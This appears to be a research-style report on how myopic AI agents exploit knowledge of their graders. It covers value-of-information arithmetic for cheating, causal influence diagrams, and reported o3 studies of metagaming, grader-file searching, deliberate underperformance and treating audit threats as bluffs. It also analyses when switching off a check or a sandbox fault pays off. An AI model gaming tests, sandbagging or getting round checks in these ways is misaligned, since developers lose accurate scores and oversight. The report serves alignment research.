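# How AI agents with no goals beyond the episode exploit what they know about their grader and environment

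## Episodes, graders and agents that care about nothing later

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools, that carries out a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the output and chooses what to do next. Developers train and test agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results. An agent that knows how the scoring works, or knows of weaknesses in its environment, can sometimes raise its score by using that knowledge instead of doing the task. It can benefit from this even if it has no goals beyond the task.

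Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that computes postage from a parcel's weight and destination. The agent opens the test file and sees that the tests try only three parcels. It replaces the faulty code with code that recognises those three parcels and returns their expected prices. Every test passes, but the function can't price any other parcel.

An *episode* is one bounded run of a task, which may last seconds or days. Here it runs from the developer's instruction to the final test result. The *grader* is whatever turns the agent's work into a score, in this case the test file. Other graders are reward models (neural networks that predict how highly people would rate an output), language models acting as judges, and people. The score is the *reward*. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that behaviour that earned a high reward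 becomes more likely. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment that it should not leave, such as a container that holds the code and a command line but has no route to the internet.

The agent's handling of the three parcels was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, without doing the task. An honest fix would also have passed. But if one of the three expected prices had contradicted the written specification, no correct function could have passed. The developer would then have set an *impossible task*, which an agent can pass only by reward hacking. Researchers build such tasks on purpose because a pass leaves little doubt that the agent reward hacked.

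The agent could do this only because it knew something about its own situation. *Situational awareness* is an agent's knowledge of what it is, how developers train or test it, and what its surroundings are. The agent in the postage example knew only that there was a test file with three cases and that its work would be judged by whether it passed them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, describes a fuller awareness, in which the model understands that it is a model in a training process and what that process will reward. Carlsmith expects at least some advanced systems, such as those that work in live contact with the internet, to acquire this awareness unless developers actively prevent it, because it helps with the work and the information is available.

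The agent may have hard-coded the three prices to get a high score, or it may have repeated a pattern that training had often rewarded, without any thought of a score. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, classes this kind of hard-coding as reward hacking and distinguishes it from motivations that aim at reward itself. One way to test for such motivations is to change what the agent believes about the grader. An agent that aims at reward will write a real function if it believes that a hidden set of a hundred parcels will decide the score, while one that acts from habit may hard-code the three prices again. *Reward-seeking* can be measured as how much behaviour changes when such beliefs change. The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, sometimes gives more direct evidence. An agent is *metagaming* if it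 reasons there about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the developer described.

### Three meanings of myopia

Researchers use "myopic" (short-sighted) to describe an AI system's training, its planning or its goals. A system can be myopic in one of these senses but not another, and much confusion in the literature comes from switching between them.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on what a safely short-sighted agent would have to be like, gives a toy example in which an agent can press a button for +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. If the agent weighs the next episode's reward by a factor w relative to this one's, pressing is worth 1 − 10w, so the agent presses whenever w is below one tenth. For an agent whose goals end with the episode, w is zero, so it presses the button even if it knows about the later penalty.

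Myopic training is a property of the algorithm. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the update for an action taken at time t depends on the return that followed it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here each r is the reward at one step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the sum stops when the episode ends, training counts only results within the episode. A stricter variant sets γ to zero, so that each action is judged only by its immediate reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) expressed some hope that this variant might prevent certain failures that earn reward only after several steps, because an agent trained this way would have no reason to begin them. The drawback is that a person must judge which individual actions will turn out well in the end. *MONA* (2025) develops this into a method in which an overseer approves steps based on their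 expected later results, which the algorithm itself ignores.

Myopic planning is a limit on how far ahead the agent looks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead in its model of the world, so it never starts an investment that would take longer than that to yield a return. Such an agent might press the button because the penalty comes after the steps it plans for, even if it would have minded the penalty. Myopic planning is different from myopic training, but the two are easily confused. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, discusses myopic training under the heading "Limited planning horizon". It also notes that a naive version of such training could leave an agent incapable of long-term planning, so the two are related.

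From here on, this report discusses *myopic agents*, meaning agents whose goals concern nothing that happens after the current episode. An agent "cares" about something if its choice of action depends on what it predicts will happen to that thing. A myopic agent can be a very good planner. If its episode lasts three days, it can plan for three days, and it may know a lot about what its developers will do next week without that knowledge changing any of its choices. Its goal doesn't have to mention episodes. For example, Carlsmith describes a model that cares whether its answer is honest but doesn't care what the answer causes.

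A model trained only on reward within an episode may still learn goals that extend beyond it. Carlsmith's discussion of two concepts of an "episode" gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within a ten-minute window. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals earn the same reward unless a situation forces a choice between them. Training can discourage the longer-term goal only when pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes for a maths problem might spend them on an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within the century. It would score badly, and training would weaken whatever led to the letter. Developers can create such conflicts on purpose. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands its training, because a model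 that does understand it may choose not to act on its longer-term goal.

A model may also learn its limit in keystrokes or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) rather than in hours. A limit learned in a simulated environment where a thousand steps took a minute could then stretch over weeks of real work. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to expect goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more often. That seems right, though nobody appears to have measured it.

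### Where an episode ends

If an agent's goals end with the episode, it matters where the episode ends, and the obvious endpoint can be wrong. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The *intuitive episode* is the unit a developer would naturally pick, such as a game of chess or one conversation between a chatbot and a user, with a reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training applies pressure, and it extends as far as the consequences that affect the updates to the model's parameters. If training would never penalise a model for ignoring everything after a certain moment, the incentivized episode ends at or before that moment. A training run from January to the end of June therefore cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, and it may have a far shorter one.

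Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day either takes +1 reward for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent, where the developer has decided to call a day an episode. If training pushes the agent towards giving, the day was not the incentivized episode. He reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) with simple agents in a similar set-up. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that follows them, learned to take. Others were trained with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action. In one set of five such agents, three learned to take, but two gave almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored all reward from later days. This is probably because an agent that mostly gives has usually also received a gift from the day before, which raises its estimate of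 the reward for giving. The effect depends on the starting estimates, and these agents were very simple. Still, in these experiments, defining a day as the episode did not ensure that training encouraged agents to maximize only that day's reward.

Selection outside the main algorithm can have the same effect. If a developer trains a thousand game-playing agents over a hundred games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, an agent that sacrificed early games to prepare for the last has an advantage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a commercial version, in which a company trains a recommender to choose only the next video but scores each choice by how long the user goes on watching. The company then deploys the system, retrains it on the results and repeats. Some practitioners told the researchers that a simple version of this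 loop should eventually produce the same policy as fully long-sighted training.

Transcripts are also a poor guide to where an episode begins and ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. Suppose the postage agent has finished its task, and the developer asks it in the same conversation whether it cheated, with a separate reward for an honest answer. The answer is a new episode, so a myopic agent answering the question has no reason to protect the earlier score. Work from many transcripts can also feed into one shared reward, which makes them all part of a single episode.

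Carlsmith admits that one case is awkward for his definition. A supervisor might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to raise a company's profit in five years. If the supervisor judges well, the model that earns the most reward today could be one that really aims at profit in five years. Carlsmith still calls that goal "beyond-episode", because the updates respond to the supervisor's forecast and not to the profit itself. That is defensible, but a short feedback loop can still favour a long-term goal, so a developer who wants myopic agents cannot get them just by scoring early. The everyday sense of "episode", from first instruction to final score, is safe to use only where training puts no pressure on the model to optimise for what happens after that score.

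### Episode-reward seekers and schemers

A myopic agent could want many things within its episode, such as to satisfy its curiosity. The important case here is the *episode-reward seeker*, a myopic agent whose goal is a high reward on the current episode. It is usually contrasted with the *schemer*, which seeks reward in training as a means to goals that lie beyond the episode. Carlsmith uses "schemer" more strictly, for an agent that seeks reward in training specifically to gain power for itself or other AI systems. He compares an agent that wants reward for its own sake to an engineer who likes good performance reviews, and one that wants it as a means to an engineer who needs the reviews to get a raise and a nicer house. Both engineers study the reviewer, and their work usually looks the same. The two kinds of agent behave differently when a high score now conflicts with the schemer's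 later goals. A schemer may then do badly on purpose to hide an ability from its developers, while an episode-reward seeker will show the ability if its score depends on it. That is one reason Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates agents of this broad kind as in many ways safer than classic schemers.

It is an open question whether training produces models that seek reward or models that scheme. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but Carlsmith stresses that this doesn't settle what goal, if any, the model ends up with. He still thinks it natural to take seriously the hypothesis that the goal will be something close to reward, since such a goal leads to highly rewarded behaviour. His subjective probability of scheming is about 25%, assuming that developers have used ordinary methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat more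 than human ability on long, varied tasks.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers whether a model whose final goal is reward would want it only for the present episode or for every copy that runs on the same parameters. The essay treats a model with the wider aim as essentially a schemer. The texts that models learn from favour the wider aim because they refer to an AI system by its product name, as one individual. Training favours the narrow aim wherever episodes affect each other, since a model that helps another copy at its own expense loses reward. For near-future systems that pursue reward as their final goal, the essay tentatively puts 55% on the narrow aim, 25% on the wider aim in models that protect it from being trained away, and 20% on the wider aim in models that don't. These figures are judgements rather than experimental results.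 They suggest that a model that seeks reward only within the episode is more than a theoretical possibility, although real systems will probably mix these motives.

### The case for a harmless myopic agent

Much of the worry about situational awareness is that a model will learn it is in training, behave well so that its developers leave its goals alone, and act on those goals once it is free to. An agent that cares about nothing after the episode gains nothing by influencing whether its developers retrain, release or delete it, however well it understands those decisions. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the intuition that an agent that never gives up something now for something later has no incentive to deceive. Such an agent could still have harmful uses for knowledge about itself within the episode.

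The essay on myopia questions its own weaker claim. An agent that reasons about copies of itself, or is unsure whether it is in training, might behave as if it cared about later episodes. More relevant here, the essay says that myopic agents have an incentive to tamper with the physical machinery that produces their reward, even the brain of the person whose approval they seek. The postage agent also deceived its grader immediately, and its knowledge of the test file helped it as soon as the tests ran. The following sections test the inference, beginning with how much such knowledge helps an agent within a single episode.

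## What knowledge of the grader is worth within one episode

Suppose the postage agent can see the tests with three parcels and thinks there is an even chance that the developer will also run a second check with other parcels. Honest work passes with probability 0.6 either way. Hard-coding the prices passes with probability 0.9 if there is no second check, and never passes if there is one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so its expected reward is the probability of passing.

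Without further information, the agent expects a reward of 0.6 from honest work and 0.45 from cheating, so an agent that wants reward works honestly. If it can find out beforehand whether there is a second check, it cheats when there isn't one, expecting 0.9, and works honestly when there is, expecting 0.6. Before finding out, it therefore expects 0.75, so the information is worth 0.15 to it. The developer is worse off, because the uninformed agent delivers a working function 60% of the time, while the informed one tries to write a function in only half the cases and succeeds in 30% overall.

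### The value of information

The *value of information* of a fact is how much an agent's expected payoff rises if it learns the fact before it acts. For a fact s, an action a and a reward R:

VoI(s) = E[maxₐ E(R | a, s)] − maxₐ E(R | a)

In the first term, the agent learns s and then picks the best action given s. It doesn't yet know what it will learn, so the outer expectation averages over the possible values of s, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The second term is the most it can expect from a single action chosen without knowing s. In the example, the terms are 0.75 and 0.6.

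The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note of 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that maximises it. He wasn't quite the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof is easiest to see if each expected reward is multiplied by the probability of its case:

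| | No second check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cheating | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The uninformed agent must choose one row and gets that row's total. The informed agent can take the larger number in each column, which gives 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. It could still choose the same row in every column, so it can't expect less than the uninformed agent. It expects more unless a single row is at least as good as the others in every column. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero if every possible finding would lead to the same choice, or if the agent is already certain what it will find.

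The value of knowing whether there is a second check therefore depends on how unsure the agent is. Let q be the probability it assigns to there being no second check. Without that knowledge, cheating is worth 0.9q, which beats honest work once q exceeds two thirds. The knowledge is worth 0.3q below that point and 0.6(1 − q) above it. Its value peaks at 0.2 when q is two thirds, where the agent has no preference between honest work and cheating.

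When q is above two thirds, learning whether there is a check also has the opposite effect on the developer. An agent that puts q at 0.9 will cheat if it learns nothing, and the developer never gets a working function. If the agent can find out whether there is a check, it works honestly in the one case in ten where there is one. So knowledge of the grader makes an agent less useful if it would otherwise have worked honestly, and slightly more useful if it would otherwise have cheated.

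An agent that values the working function itself has no use for the fact. Honest work is worth 0.6 to it and cheating is worth nothing, with or without a second check, so honest work is the better choice in both cases. The agent may still have good reason to read the tests, since it might learn from them that the developer wants prices in cents, for example. So opening the test file is weak evidence of what an agent wants, and what it does next is stronger evidence.

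All of these values arise within the episode. The formula has no discount factor, and R is the reward for the current episode only. Even if the agent knew that the developer would delete the model a minute after scoring it, learning about the second check would still be worth 0.15.

### Facts that open new actions

Suppose the task is impossible, so honest work never passes, and cheating has the same chances as before. An agent that doesn't know whether there is a second check cheats and expects 0.45. If it learns that there is no second check, it cheats and expects 0.9. If it learns that there is one, it expects 0 whatever it does. The average is still 0.45, so knowing whether the check exists adds nothing.

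But suppose the agent learns how to get past the check, for instance because a setting in its environment switches the check off. It can then cheat with a 0.9 chance of passing in either case. On the impossible task, this knowledge is worth 0.45, because it doubles the agent's expected reward from 0.45 to 0.9. On the original task it was worth 0.3, because honest work already offered 0.6, and the agent would have stopped working honestly altogether.

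Learning that a check exists helps the agent choose between actions it already had, while learning how to switch the check off gives it a new action. Good's theorem covers only the first kind of learning because it assumes, as Skyrms notes, that the agent has equivalent actions before and after it learns. The second kind doesn't need such a theorem, since adding an option can't lower the value of the best one available.

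A new action can often be redescribed as an old one. If any of a thousand settings might switch off the check, the agent could already have guessed the right one, and learning its name only tells the agent which known action works. But in practice, an agent can only weigh actions it has thought of. Hiding whether a check exists can keep the agent working honestly on a task it can do. It makes no difference on the impossible task, where the agent cheats anyway and would benefit only from finding a way past the check.

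### Which facts a myopic agent can use

Knowing which variables affect which others is often enough to tell whether a fact could be useful to an agent at all. An influence diagram shows these relationships as arrows between nodes, with one node for the agent's decision, one for its payoff (its "utility") and others for the remaining variables. In a *causal* influence diagram, the arrows stand for cause and effect, and an arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to predict what a trained system has reason to find out or influence. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), calls the reason to find out a useful fact an "observation incentive".

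Everitt and colleagues say that a variable X has value of information if adding an arrow from X to the decision raises the highest expected utility the agent can reach. The definition applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the new arrow would create a loop. For problems with one decision, they prove that the diagram alone is enough to tell whether X can have value. The diagram allows X to have value exactly when, with the arrow added, some path still connects X to a utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

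Two rules determine whether a path connects. The path is open where influence runs through a variable, or spreads out from it in both directions, unless the agent observes that variable. The path is closed where two arrows point to the same variable, unless the agent observes that variable or something it affects.

In the postage example, the second check affects the score, which is the agent's utility. The agent observes nothing between them, so the path is open and knowing about the check can have value. The developer's plan for retraining the model instead affects the model's future parameters, and so does the score. The only path from the plan to the score runs through those parameters, where the two arrows meet head to head. The agent can't observe the parameters when it chooses, so the path is closed and knowing the plan has no value to an episode-reward seeker. A schemer, though, cares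 about what the future model will do, so the future parameters affect its utility directly and the path from the plan is open.

Applied to the kinds of fact an agent might come across, the test gives roughly this division:

| Fact | Use to an episode-reward seeker | Further use to an agent with later goals |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule | Shows which outputs score well | Shows how to keep training from changing its goals |
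| The contents of hidden tests | Supplies answers to hard-code | Little |
| A fault in the sandbox | May lead to the answers or the grader | May let it escape or leave something for later runs |
| The date of release | None, unless it helps predict the grading | Shows how long to wait |
| How training will change the model | None | Shows which behaviour to avoid showing |

A schemer also needs reward during training, so it can use nearly everything that helps an episode-reward seeker. An agent with a short horizon has no use for the facts in the lower rows of the list, but it can still use those in the upper rows, which are about the grader.

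The release date matters to an episode-reward seeker only as a clue to its score. A developer who is about to release a model may have become more cautious and added human reviewers, so an agent that doesn't know about the reviewers can use the date to guess at them. Once the agent knows exactly who will score it and how, the date adds nothing. The same is true of facts that seem more closely tied to the agent, such as which company trained it or which server it runs on.

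Knowing about a review is useful to the agent only if the review can still lower its score, even if that happens days later. Developers can make it unclear when a score is final by going back to edit the rewards of past episodes. Carlsmith warns that this could train a model to care that the stored number never changes. Such a model would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, while its developers might still think of it as limited to one short episode.

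The same diagrams show how a sandbox fault can change an agent's incentives. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between a variable that an agent would benefit from setting and one that it can use its decision to influence. They find that an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if arrows lead from its decision to the variable and on to its utility. Any reward-seeking agent would benefit from setting its own grader, but in a sound sandbox no arrow runs from its decision to the grader, so it has no incentive to influence the grader. A fault that lets the agent edit the test file adds that arrow and makes the incentive possible.

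The test shows only that a fact could be valuable. On the impossible task, there was an open path from the second check to the score, but knowing whether the check existed was worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues say that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal structure. An agent in a real sandbox makes many decisions, including whether to look around at all. The single-decision result still applies if the decision is the choice of a complete policy for the episode, or a single step with the agent's later behaviour held fixed.

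### The argument that one episode is enough

Carlsmith counts goals beyond the episode among the requirements for scheming. A forum reply to his report argues that this requirement is mostly unnecessary, because an AI that aims at human ratings and has situational awareness will behave like a schemer even if it cares only about a single episode.

The reply imagines an AI that has the chance to seize its raters and put them in suits that can only give a thumbs-up. The AI first gets this chance during training, in a simulation. It understands that the people it could seize are simulated and that real people outside would give it a bad rating for seizing them, so it leaves them alone, and training reinforces this reasoning. Later it gets the same chance outside the simulation, where the people it can seize are the ones whose ratings count, and the same reasoning leads it to seize them. The AI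 never plans for a later episode or sets out to deceive anyone.

This has the same structure as the postage example. The raters outside the simulation are the second check, and an AI that knows whether they exist can tell which of two known actions will score better. A developer who saw only the training runs would see good behaviour, as with a schemer. Carlsmith accepts that an episode-reward seeker would try to take control of the reward process if that increased its reward within the episode. He adds that a model with goals limited to the episode may pretend to be more benign than it is, for example to avoid being shut down partway through, and that over long episodes this can look much like scheming.

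The argument rests on the premise that the AI aims at ratings. One participant in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* defends something close to this premise, expecting that enough pressure to earn good human ratings will make an AI aim at the rating process itself. The other replies that such training rewards a mixture of what looks good and what is good, so the AI should come to care somewhat about what is good, and that concern should count against a drastic plan to control what its raters see. Experiments can at least show that the pressure exists. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated user feedback and found that the models reliably learned manipulation and deception to get positive feedback. But a model can learn to manipulate raters without aiming at ratings, just as the postage agent might hard-code prices from habit.

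Even if the premise holds, the AI has to be able to carry out the plan before the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, taking over the reward process would take at least six months, so an agent with a shorter episode has no incentive to start. An agent fixing a postage function would have to get the thumbs-up suits onto the raters before they rated its work, which would be hard to do in the time the fix takes.

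The agent might also misjudge whether it is in a simulation, and its short horizon makes it easier to catch when it does. Suppose seizing the raters has the same payoffs as cheating in the postage example, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody outside is watching. Its expected payoff is 0.63 from seizing them and 0.6 from behaving well, so it seizes them despite a 30% chance that its developers are watching. A schemer that expected to lose its chance at later goals if caught would probably wait for better odds. So the reply seems right that an AI can behave well in training and badly outside it without any long-term goal, but such an AI may be less careful than a schemer to avoid being found out.

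### Costs, mistakes and habits

Good's theorem applies when gathering information has no downside, but looking for facts about a grader usually has one. On the original postage task, the agent might spend time searching for signs of a second check and have less left for writing the function. If the search is certain to reveal whether there is a second check, it raises the expected reward as long as the chance of honest success stays above 0.3, half its original level. The risk of discovery is a tighter limit. If the developer notices the search with probability d and then gives a score of zero, the expected reward from searching falls from 0.75 to 0.75(1 − d), so searching no longer helps once d reaches 0.2.

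These limits are looser on the impossible task. The agent has no honest work to neglect while it searches, so even a small chance of finding a way past the check makes searching worthwhile, provided that it doesn't lower the score or leave too little time to cheat. A search that is sure to find a way past is worthwhile as long as the risk of a zero score is below one half. There is therefore some reason to expect agents to search hardest on tasks they can't do properly.

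A short horizon limits how much reward an agent will give up for information. Suppose a search lowers reward by 0.2 once and uncovers a fact that raises it by 0.15 in each of a hundred episodes. An agent that cares about all hundred should search once and pass on the result, but an episode-reward seeker shouldn't search.

Testing something can change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. An agent that tests a monitor by setting it off does something similar. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a stranger case, in which a reliable predictor guesses whether the agent will look out of the window before it picks one of two boxes. If the predictor expects it to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. An agent that thinks the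 two predictions equally likely expects $1 from the white box if it doesn't look. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this, so it takes the black box. By its original estimate that box is worth only $0.50, so it does better not to look, even though looking is free. Developers can run the same model many times before they set a task, so they could predict its behavior in this way and place their checks to match.

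Most information an agent picks up will be uncertain. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to agents that update their probabilities on uncertain evidence. Suppose the postage agent finds a note about whether there is a second check, and notes like it are right 80% of the time. The agent will cheat if the note reports no second check, which is worth 0.72, and work honestly if it reports one, which is worth 0.6. The agent expects 0.66 on average, so the note is worth 0.06. A note that was right less than two thirds of the time would be worth nothing, because the agent would work honestly whatever it reported.

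An agent that trusts its sources too much can do worse by reading them. If it takes every such note as certain and the notes are no better than a coin toss, it passes only 52.5% of the time, against 60% for an agent that never looked. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the payoff an agent expects given its own beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 held a wrong belief about how they were scored. A mistaken belief can prompt a search as well as misdirect one. An agent convinced that a hidden answer file exists has a reason to look for it, and whoever runs the sandbox has to deal with the search whether or not the file exists.

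The theorem also assumes that the agent will use what it learns to maximise its payoff. Skyrms mentions a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then chooses the worst action. The theorem also fails for some more realistic agents. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. A language model with no definite probability that a second check exists may be an agent of this kind, although it could still notice that a check has been switched off and exploit that.

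A model that hard-codes prices out of habit gains nothing from learning about a second check, because it will hard-code them either way. Training can also establish a habit of searching the sandbox if searching has often led to higher rewards, and the model may then keep searching in episodes where this loses more reward than it gains. The calculation gives the reward available to an agent that uses its knowledge well, and only experiments can show how closely real models follow it.

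## How a model works out what the grader rewards, and whether it acts on it

To exploit its grader, the postage agent first needs some belief about what the grader rewards, and sometimes the prompt supplies one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks for an odd number, while metadata in the same message describes a grader that rewards even numbers. An unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 gave an even number.

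The agent may also find the grader among its files. In another test, a version of o3 found a script called grader.py in its sandbox that checked for a certain way of parsing strings. The model added that pattern to its code, where it served no purpose except to satisfy the check. Models also look for graders deliberately. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, versions of o3 with command-line access searched for or opened grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues include runs in which the model noticed a grader while exploring and then opened it, so these figures don't show how often it set out to cheat.

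Other beliefs come from training. Papers about a benchmark often explain how its scoring works, and a model that has learned from them may know about a hidden test before it opens any files. Its memory of such material can be vague. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), an OpenAI study of o3's reasoning, found that the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five tests of misbehaviour. It seemed to associate "Redwood" loosely with deception, evaluation and alignment.

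A model can also carry over expectations from its many earlier training tasks. In one transcript, o3 reasons that its answers usually count as correct if the tests pass, and acts on that. Such a belief doesn't have to rest on evidence from the current sandbox, so the model can hold it confidently even where it is false.

### Metagaming during o3's training

The postage agent is metagaming when it reasons about whether a hidden second check will run after it submits. Reading a test file that the developer gave it doesn't count, because the file is part of the scenario. Metagaming includes more than suspecting an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. An agent that avoids a forbidden command only because a monitor might notice is also metagaming, even if the work is real and there is no monitor.

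Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI wasn't training it on alignment tasks then. On capability tests, it stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test, according to an automated monitor that read the chains of thought. Training seems to have made the model think about tests more often, but it didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it to.

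In Log Falsification, a test that pressures the model to falsify readings that exceed a limit, the share of runs with metagaming rose steadily during training while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The rise therefore can't be explained by longer chains of thought having more room for remarks about grading. The model's actions changed too, as it more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed must exist.

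Incentives also affected how often the model remarked on being evaluated. In one version of a question-answering test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its release, and in another, that scoring below it will. Such remarks became more common during training only in the first version, where the model has an apparent reason to do badly on purpose. This fits the earlier argument about the value of information. If high scores have no drawback, the model should answer well whoever is watching, so it gains nothing by working out what the test is for. But a model that cared about its own release would also have more reason to think about the test in the first version, so the result doesn't show that the model cared only about the episode.

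Although the model reasoned more about graders, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments in this part of the run. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended close to where it began. So the rise in metagaming can't be used to measure how often models cheat. Metagaming may have increased because guessing what a grader rewards is often a good way to find out what the task requires. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that it is broadly useful for getting high rewards, and they report that it also rose during more recent training runs.

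This reasoning is hard to track because of its vocabulary. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it from outside the scenario. Finding these terms required extensive reading by hand, since a simple search for "grader" or "test" would have missed them.

### What remained after safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training and released it. The share of runs with metagaming changed very differently from one test to another:

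| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Question-answering, where high scores block release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On Log Falsification, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming fell too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations. The model may have learned to report the readings honestly for good reasons, and so no longer needed to think about who was checking. Or it may have kept thinking about the grader without writing it down. They couldn't yet tell which was right. On the question-answering test, however, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of runs to 10.8%.

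The second explanation is worrying because a drop in visible metagaming would look like progress even though nothing had improved. Training directly against visible reasoning could make this more likely. Some evidence suggests that models can represent a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor reading the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

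Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies to the public. These figures come from different models and count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### Hints about reward against direct instructions

A chain of thought that often mentions grading doesn't show what the model would do if the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion post on the same o3 run, describes a minimal test of this. A hint in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn reward, but the direct instruction is to do something else. The test has so little scenario that the model doesn't need to work out whether it is real.

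The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It also responded to the hint's meaning, following it when a field was called "score" or "grade" but not when the same field was called something like "cost" or "loss". It followed the "score" and "grade" hints more often as training went on. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the late version decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

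Telling the model not to follow the hint didn't fully stop it. It still sometimes did so when the prompt described this as misaligned and emphatically ruled it out, when an audit was almost certain, or when the prompt promised that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of these runs, the model convinced itself that the threat of review was a bluff.

These prompts included a warning that someone would check the answer or read the reasoning, but such a review would not in itself take away the reward. So we would roughly expect an agent that cares only about the episode to ignore the warning, whereas a schemer might fear being retrained. But a model that dismisses the warning as a bluff seems to have considered review undesirable, which makes the result harder to interpret.

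### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may act on a belief that it never writes down, or write at length about its grader without this affecting what it does. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore changed models' beliefs directly and measured the effect on behaviour, using a method they call *Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning*.

The researchers begin with a coding choice that doesn't affect whether a program works. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers write a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. A language model splits the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. A second set of documents,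 matched in size, describes users who prefer loops. The researchers then train a copy of the model to predict the text of both sets, about 20 million tokens in all. They train a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.

Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. Suppose 90% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions, but only 30% of the second copy's do. The gap is then 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. In general, if R is the share of programs with some feature f:

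gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f)

A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so when the researchers average over several features, they convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting.

The documents include a rival preference because a model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions may conclude that users want them too, and write them to please users rather than the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and began to use comprehensions. When the documents set two authorities against each other, the model can't satisfy one by pleasing the other.

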